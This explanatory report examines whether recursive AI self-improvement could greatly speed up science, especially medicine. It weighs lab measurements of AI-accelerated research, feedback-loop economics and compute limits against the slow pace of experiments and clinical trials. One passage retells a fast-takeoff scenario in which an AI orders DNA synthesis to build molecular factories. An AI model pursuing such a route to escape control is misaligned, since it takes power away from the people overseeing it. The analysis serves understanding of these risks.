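# Self-improving AI and the pace of science: the case for a large speed-up and the limits set by experiments and clinical trials

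## What does the argument claim?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research and engineering to produce more capable AI systems, which then produce their own successors in the same way. In the strict sense, no human researchers take part. Many people who expect this also expect it to speed up the rest of science, especially medicine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast that AI could fit many decades of progress in biology and medicine into one. Critics and some of the forecasters reply that experiments, manufacturing and clinical trials take time that intelligence alone cannot remove.

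The argument has five links:

1. AI systems do AI research.
2. This produces better AI, and produces it faster.
3. The better AI can do research in other fields.
4. Those fields make discoveries faster.
5. The discoveries become tested treatments, materials and machines.

A person can accept the argument's early steps and reject the later ones, and much of the public disagreement comes from people arguing about different steps.

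### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for the first two links in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people needed to make.

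The weak point is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine may manage only a slightly better one, and the next improvement may be harder to find. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", at first argued that a middling pace was very unlikely. His blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2008) said that the process should either flatline or "FOOM", meaning accelerate explosively. Five years later, his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the size of the returns to self-improvement as an open problem and illustrated it with a nuclear reactor. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron leads. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every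 two minutes. By analogy, self-improving AI might fizzle, grow steadily as the world economy does, or explode, depending on how much new ability each unit of ability produces.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that Good's intelligence explosion might not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the self-improvement loop. They ask whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed.

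### Three uses of one term

At its loosest, "recursive self-improvement" covers any technology that helps to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could describe almost any technology in human history. For example, engineers use computers to design the next generation of computer chips. But this feedback loop is weak. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel much slower computers would lengthen the doubling time of chip performance from eighteen months to nineteen, and that much faster computers would shorten it to seventeen, because computing power was not what limited their work.

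Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI research in which AI does most of the work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the company is probably heading into this future, and the company's internal evidence concerns work of this kind. But Anthropic reserves the term for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the research organisation Forethought deliberately applies the term to the whole range, from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. People who agree on the facts about an AI laboratory can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

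Autonomy is also different from acceleration, though writers often confuse the two. A laboratory with no human researchers could slow down as the easy improvements ran out, while one whose staff still set the direction could speed up for years.

### Where the chain can break

AI can be good at AI research without making AI progress much faster. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on a chip. If that code already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency, no programmer can more than double it. AI that excels at this kind of task would speed up progress only briefly, unless it also learned to speed up the parts of the work that remained slow.

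AI can also become far better at AI research without becoming far better at biology. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving itself. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, mainly in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI might solve long-standing mathematical problems and suggest new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remained slow. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, but reports no measurement of this. Cunningham and colleagues consider such transfer possible, because a narrow system built to improve on a benchmark might find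 a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

Even if the skills do transfer and AI reasons about cells as well as the best biologists do, biology may not make discoveries much faster, because somebody still has to find out which of the new ideas are true. This step, called validation, means checking a prediction or a product against the physical world, in a laboratory, in patients or in use. Validation slows AI research less because its experiments, though they use a great deal of computing power, mostly run inside a computer. Testing a claim about what a molecule does to a liver usually requires a liver or a substitute for one.

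Discoveries can then pile up faster than anyone turns them into something useful. Within weeks, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important systems, and fixing them became the slow part of the work. In medicine the gap is much longer. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, traced the history of research on drug targets, the molecules in the body on which drugs act. They found a measurable pattern of growth in this research for 102 of the drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. The median time from the start of that growth was 28 years to the first clinical trials and 36 years to approval. Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Most of the 36 years passed before any patient took the drug, so faster science could save a lot of time, but about eight years went to testing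 in people, which is harder to speed up by thinking.

The dispute over validation therefore concerns the last two links, the speed of discovery and the move from discovery to use. It is mainly among people who already accept that AI will become a very able researcher. Even the fastest scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes a physical step, in which the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some with a 72-hour turnaround, and uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories. The scenario depends on a few such rounds being enough. Anthropic expects large benefits, and quick ones in some fields, but writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

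The last three links also don't depend on self-improvement, because an AI system that human researchers built in the ordinary way could do biology too. Self-improvement would change how soon very capable systems arrive and how much faster they produce ideas than laboratories and hospitals can test them.

### How a drug reaches patients

Hopes are highest in medicine, where validation also takes longest, so the argument depends heavily on how drug development works. The stages below are those used in the United States.

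Drug development begins in the laboratory. Researchers may learn something about a disease that suggests how to stop it, or they may test many compounds in the hope that one has a useful effect, according to Biotility, a University of Florida centre. They then study how the body might absorb and break down the most promising compounds, and test them in animals for harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. Its *Step 3*, a public guide to research in people, states that this preclinical work "is not a substitute" for studying how a drug interacts with the human body. Before studies in people start, the developer must send the FDA its animal and toxicity data, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the proposed studies. The agency has 30 days to review them.

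A clinical trial is a planned test of a treatment in people. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, usually healthy volunteers (for cancer drugs, patients), and raise the dose to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In Phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease to gather more safety data and get an early idea of whether it works. The FDA says these studies are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. Phase 3 is meant to answer that question in a much larger group, and because it is larger and longer, it is also more likely to reveal side effects that are rarer or take longer to appear.

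The order of the trial phases matters because Phase 1 finds the doses for Phase 2, and researchers use the Phase 2 data to design Phase 3. Each trial's minimum length depends on its endpoint, the outcome it measures, such as survival, fractures or lung capacity. If the endpoint is survival after five years, the full result cannot arrive until five years after the last patient joins.

After Phase 3, the developer applies for permission to sell the drug, normally with data from two large controlled trials, and FDA specialists review the evidence. Monitoring continues after approval in Phase 4, with several thousand patients.

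Figures for the stages vary by source. The FDA's guide gives the length of a typical study, while *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports how long approved drugs spent in each stage, using data from 2011 to 2020. The times for whole stages are longer, presumably because a stage can include several studies with gaps between them. For pass rates, the FDA's guide gives undated round percentages, while Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* uses records from the data firm Citeline for 2014 to 2023.

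| Stage | People | Length of a study (FDA) | Average time in stage | Share that pass (FDA) | Share that pass (Norstella) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 2.3 years | about 70% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | about 33% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years | 25–30% | 55% |
| FDA review | none | – | 1.3 years | – | 92% |

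The two sets of pass rates differ sharply for Phase 3 but imply similar overall odds of success: multiplying Norstella's four rates gives 6.7%, and multiplying the FDA's three gives 6 to 7%. Norstella's rates are the better guide to where drugs fail because they come from records covering a stated period, and they are lowest at Phase 2.

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites three figures that often appear in writing about AI and medicine: a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, 12 to 15 years from research to approval, and a 7.9% chance of approval for a drug that enters Phase 1.

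The 8.3-year figure comes from *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022), which used FDA review documents to measure the time from the first study in humans to approval. It includes the FDA's review and covers only drugs that were approved. The stage times in the table add up to 10.5 years, but that is an average, which a few very slow drugs can pull well above the median. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* measured from the developer's application to begin human trials and covered 340 drugs approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs in at least one of the FDA's expedited programmes took a median of 7.0 years to reach approval, and the rest took 8.3, which matches Brown's figure by coincidence.

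The FDA's review accounts for little of this. OpenAI reports that review time has fallen since 1992 from 26.6 months to 9.9, and says the trials are the bottleneck.

The conventional estimate of 12 to 15 years for the whole path is less precise. *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning* puts it at 10 to 15 years, barely changed in two decades. The start of "research" is harder to date than the first dose in a human, and counting from the earliest work on the target gives a figure closer to the 36 years of McNamee and colleagues. Subtracting 8.3 years from 12 to 15 leaves roughly four to seven for discovery and preclinical work, the stage most open to AI working at a computer. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures aren't directly comparable.

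The 7.9% comes from a report on clinical success rates from 2011 to 2020 by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association. The 6.7% is a more recent figure from Norstella, which describes a steady fall from one analysis to the next. An older benchmark put the rate at 10%. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that the usual method of following drugs from phase to phase can bias such results, and instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase 1 with the number approved. The exact percentage is therefore debatable, but the rough scale is clear. At 7.9%, about thirteen drugs enter human trials for every one that reaches the market, and at 6.7% about fifteen do.

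## Is AI's help with AI research strong enough to feed on itself?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and run many of their experiments. How much this speeds up AI progress is harder to establish, because a company can finish far more work without building much better models. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must also help enough with the next one to keep the pace rising. Measurements from 2026 make a real speed-up likely, at least at Anthropic, but do not settle whether it can sustain itself.

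### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of their value.

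Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in a personal analysis why the overstatement could be large. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every piece of code needs its share of the other work. Then even instant code could only double their output. If output has risen eightfold, engineers must be producing much more code for each hour of other work, much of it presumably code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. In one such case, reported by Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

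Staff estimates have a different weakness, which is that people can misjudge their own speed badly. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, while believing that it made them faster. The tools have improved too much since then for the 19% figure to be a guide to today's, but the misjudgement may well persist. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and thought it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and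 framing.

Anthropic's other two measurements test the model directly. In one, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the latest result doesn't mean that real training runs will become 52 times faster. But comparing models on the same task is sound, and it shows very fast improvement at one kind of research work, where someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result.

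Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked these moments for the researchers' bad choices. On 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% on the same moments is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, if one trusts Claude as the judge.

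Claude has also run one research project from start to finish. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

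People have become the slow part of some of Anthropic's work, because engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public service.

### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

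All of these figures describe tasks, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses more directly how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

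The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was "around twice" the old rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

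Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that on these figures AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

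The 80% matters a lot here, because AI progress has sped up before for another reason. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can evidently produce a speed-up as large as the recent one, which METR attributes mainly to AI researchers. But most of METR's comparison period falls after April 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier speed-up.

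Outsiders can't check much of this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate before or after. The scores of unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

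In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less cautious, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

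### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's AI agents are much better at some research tasks than others. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000.

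Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) correctly points out that this measures how long the agents run, not how much they discover. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

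By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. The news site Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet only Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up, so the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to whether progress is accelerating.

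In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve later systems. This is the loose sense of the term, and it needn't contradict the October finding. If AI research gets harder each year, a company may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its rate of progress.

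### When does a feedback loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues built a model that weighs AI's growing help with research against the growing difficulty of that research. The model is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

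The model begins with a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given ability. Their rate of progress depends on how many researchers there are and how good the algorithms already are. Past progress can speed up further progress by providing better tools, or slow it down because people find the easy ideas first.

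Suppose that efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a year, so it grows by 10%. Later it reaches 200, with the same number of researchers:

- If they now add 15 a year, growth has fallen to 7.5%, and progress is fading.
- If they add 20, growth is still 10%.
- If they add 30, growth has risen to 15%, and progress is accelerating with no extra researchers.

The growth rate rises only if doubling efficiency more than doubles the yearly improvement, meaning that the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to efficiency exceeds one. Economists have found values well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required more and more researchers. Past data on software and AI algorithms also give values that are too low when people do all the research.

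AI adds a second route, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

*direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1*

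Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.2%. The loop then contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8. Because this is below one, growth slows down even though AI is doing useful research. If models become twice as helpful to researchers, the loop contributes 0.8, the total rises to 1.2, and growth speeds up. A modest improvement in AI's usefulness can therefore turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. If human judgement, chips or data then run short, extra capability speeds up research less, the total falls back below one, and the acceleration ends.

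The paper also considers economic feedback loops, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. These loops could add to the acceleration, but they work more slowly.

### How close is AI to the threshold?

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed one.

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, AI researchers and experimental compute. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort both grow about threefold a year, so this factor is 1. The second factor is how much capability responds to better algorithms. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a model's score on the index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The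 third factor is how much research effort rises with each point on the index, which nobody has measured well. For the product of the three to exceed one, effort has to rise by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the product would exceed one for Anthropic if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

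To get the observed figure, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The two models are 16 points apart. If AI's help grew from nothing to the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff survey, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. At 15% per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

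The 9% is a high estimate for two reasons. First, staff probably overestimate their gains, and technical workers in METR's broader survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Second, labour is only one part of research effort. If experimental compute matters as much as labour, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the return per point falls to about 4%.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The paper's figure of threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the formula would give a threshold of about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that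 the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing ninefold a year and efficiency still threefold, the threshold would double to about 31%.

The paper's conclusion that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable, but it depends on inputs that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI was quickly becoming more useful to researchers. The latest point on the index probably brought more than the first, and it is the one that matters for what happens next.

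### What the newer measurements add

METR published its assessment seven weeks after the paper. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more research labour is needed to double the pace of AI progress. She reasons that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, to between four and nine times its old level. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old level. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about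 twelve times from the company's internal models.

Cotra's figure is very uncertain and the staff's figure has the same weakness as the earlier survey, so the match between ten and twelve is only weak evidence. But a rise from four to twelve would matter for the calibration. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity triples in about eight points. If the models behind the twelvefold figure score fewer than eight points above those behind the fourfold one, the self-reported gain per point is above the threshold. If labour is only half of research effort, the gap would have to be less than about four points.

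METR's doubling doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were not fixed while the pace rose. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) of Forethought, who has studied this feedback loop for years, considers what the assessment implies for each step of the loop. He now thinks that rising capability adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about how far extra labour speeds up research when experiments need chips. Overall, he sees evidence for accelerating progress but thinks it "could still go either way".

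Another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast in public models too, and are getting harder to measure. The measurement problem makes it harder to estimate the number missing from the calibration, which is the return to each further point of ability.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

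The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive involves only the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms, so crossing the threshold would not by itself make AI better at biology.

To model whether broad capabilities accelerate as well, the paper adds a term for how quickly the benefit of better algorithms on broad tasks grows or shrinks as the algorithms improve. If each gain in efficiency adds less to a model's skill at clinical or factory work than the one before, this term is negative, and broad progress can slow down while narrow progress speeds up. The most likely cause is data, because a computer can generate and mark unlimited programming problems but can't do the same for questions like which patients will react badly to a new drug.

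The measurements so far mostly cover narrow tasks. Anthropic's test of training code has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents do far better at some jobs than others. A doubled pace on such measures is good evidence that AI is getting better at improving AI, but much weaker evidence about progress in medicine.

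### Can research speed up without more chips?

Even the narrow loop may need a lot of compute for experiments, as well as clever researchers. Most ideas for improving AI fail, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether one works. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to the final training of models, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a product.

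In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI progress could accelerate without more chips. If AI can do all of the research, an advance that halves the computing power a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If twice the research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement arrives sooner than the last. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that many experiments need, and better researchers can choose more informative experiments, so they can learn more with the same chips.

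In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later wrote the economics paper with Cunningham, asked whether labour can replace chips. They collected data on wages, staff and computing power at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily swap one input for the other, it will buy much more of whichever becomes relatively cheaper. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, which favours Eth and Davidson. But useful experiments may need to be close in size to the best current models, which have kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, labour and compute became complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to decide between the two models.

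METR's assessment has since narrowed the range. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Davidson notes that this counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps. A milder view is that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He finds that more plausible, and the doubling doesn't test it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

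Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pretraining had been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once there is too little computing power to exploit them, so progress stops until more chips arrive. They also offer a more hopeful reading, that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models, and would have looked for other kinds if their supply of chips had been fixed.

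AI researchers therefore also have to wait for experiments, even though these all run on computers. If a test requires training a model for a week, the result takes a week, however quickly an AI system thought of the test. More chips let researchers run more tests at once and can shorten some of them. Smaller tests are quicker, but they can give misleading results for methods that only work well at large scale.

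## Which sciences can move at computer speed, and which wait for physical experiments?

AI researchers can test their ideas entirely on a computer, although a training run may take a week. Most sciences have to test their ideas on physical things, and the time and money needed to find out that an idea is wrong differ enormously between fields. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect these differences to decide where AI speeds up science most. They think the cost of producing a hypothesis will fall towards zero, while the cost of testing one will barely change without heavy investment in laboratories. The acceleration may then be "highly jagged", with the fastest progress in fields where a computer can do the checking.

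| Field | How researchers learn that an idea is wrong | Wait for one result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker rejects a step | Seconds |
| Protein production | They mix the ingredients and measure the protein | About a day |
| Inorganic crystals | They heat powders and take an x-ray pattern | Hours to make and measure, sometimes years to settle |
| Crops | They grow the plants in several climates | One or more growing seasons |
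| Particle physics | They look for the predicted effect in a giant detector | Years, if they have to build the detector first |

### Mathematics, where a computer checks the answer

A result from September 2026 shows how fast research can go without physical tests. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations could break down, meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly would reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's AI agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

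OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so nobody had to guess which was true. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result to build on, and shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started.

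GPT‑6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A dispute over credit followed because the rumour concerned related work by two mathematicians outside OpenAI.

OpenAI executives put the cost of this speed in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Across all the problems the company tried, its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. About 130 billion of them went into Navier–Stokes, which would cost roughly $6.5 million at that price,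 though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the more capable internal model costs to run.

The money paid for a great many attempts at once. A proof checker finds a faulty step within seconds and a failed proof does no damage, so thousands of agents can try different approaches at the same time. Programming has the same advantage, which is one reason the narrow capabilities that matter for AI research have improved so fast.

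The proof is about the equations, though, not real fluids. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing one at some point before that. OpenAI notes that researchers would have to track the fluid's particles individually to follow it further.

Some sciences that study the real world can still automate most of their work. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AUTOCOG, a system that designs a psychology experiment, runs it online with human participants, compares rival theories against the data, revises the theory and starts again. Software can run the whole cycle because this research needs no laboratory or fieldwork, although people still have to take part in each experiment. The paper argues that the main difficulty is the creative work of learning from how existing models fail, not just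 collecting data or building models. A more capable AI could therefore make a large difference in fields like this, where data arrive quickly.

### Laboratory biology

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, so an AI system can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a compound fails to stop cancer cells from growing, the theory behind it may be wrong, the compound may never have entered the cells, or somebody may have mixed the solution badly. AI systems have to learn from such results over days to months. The paper notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but says the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis,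 is still often anecdotal.

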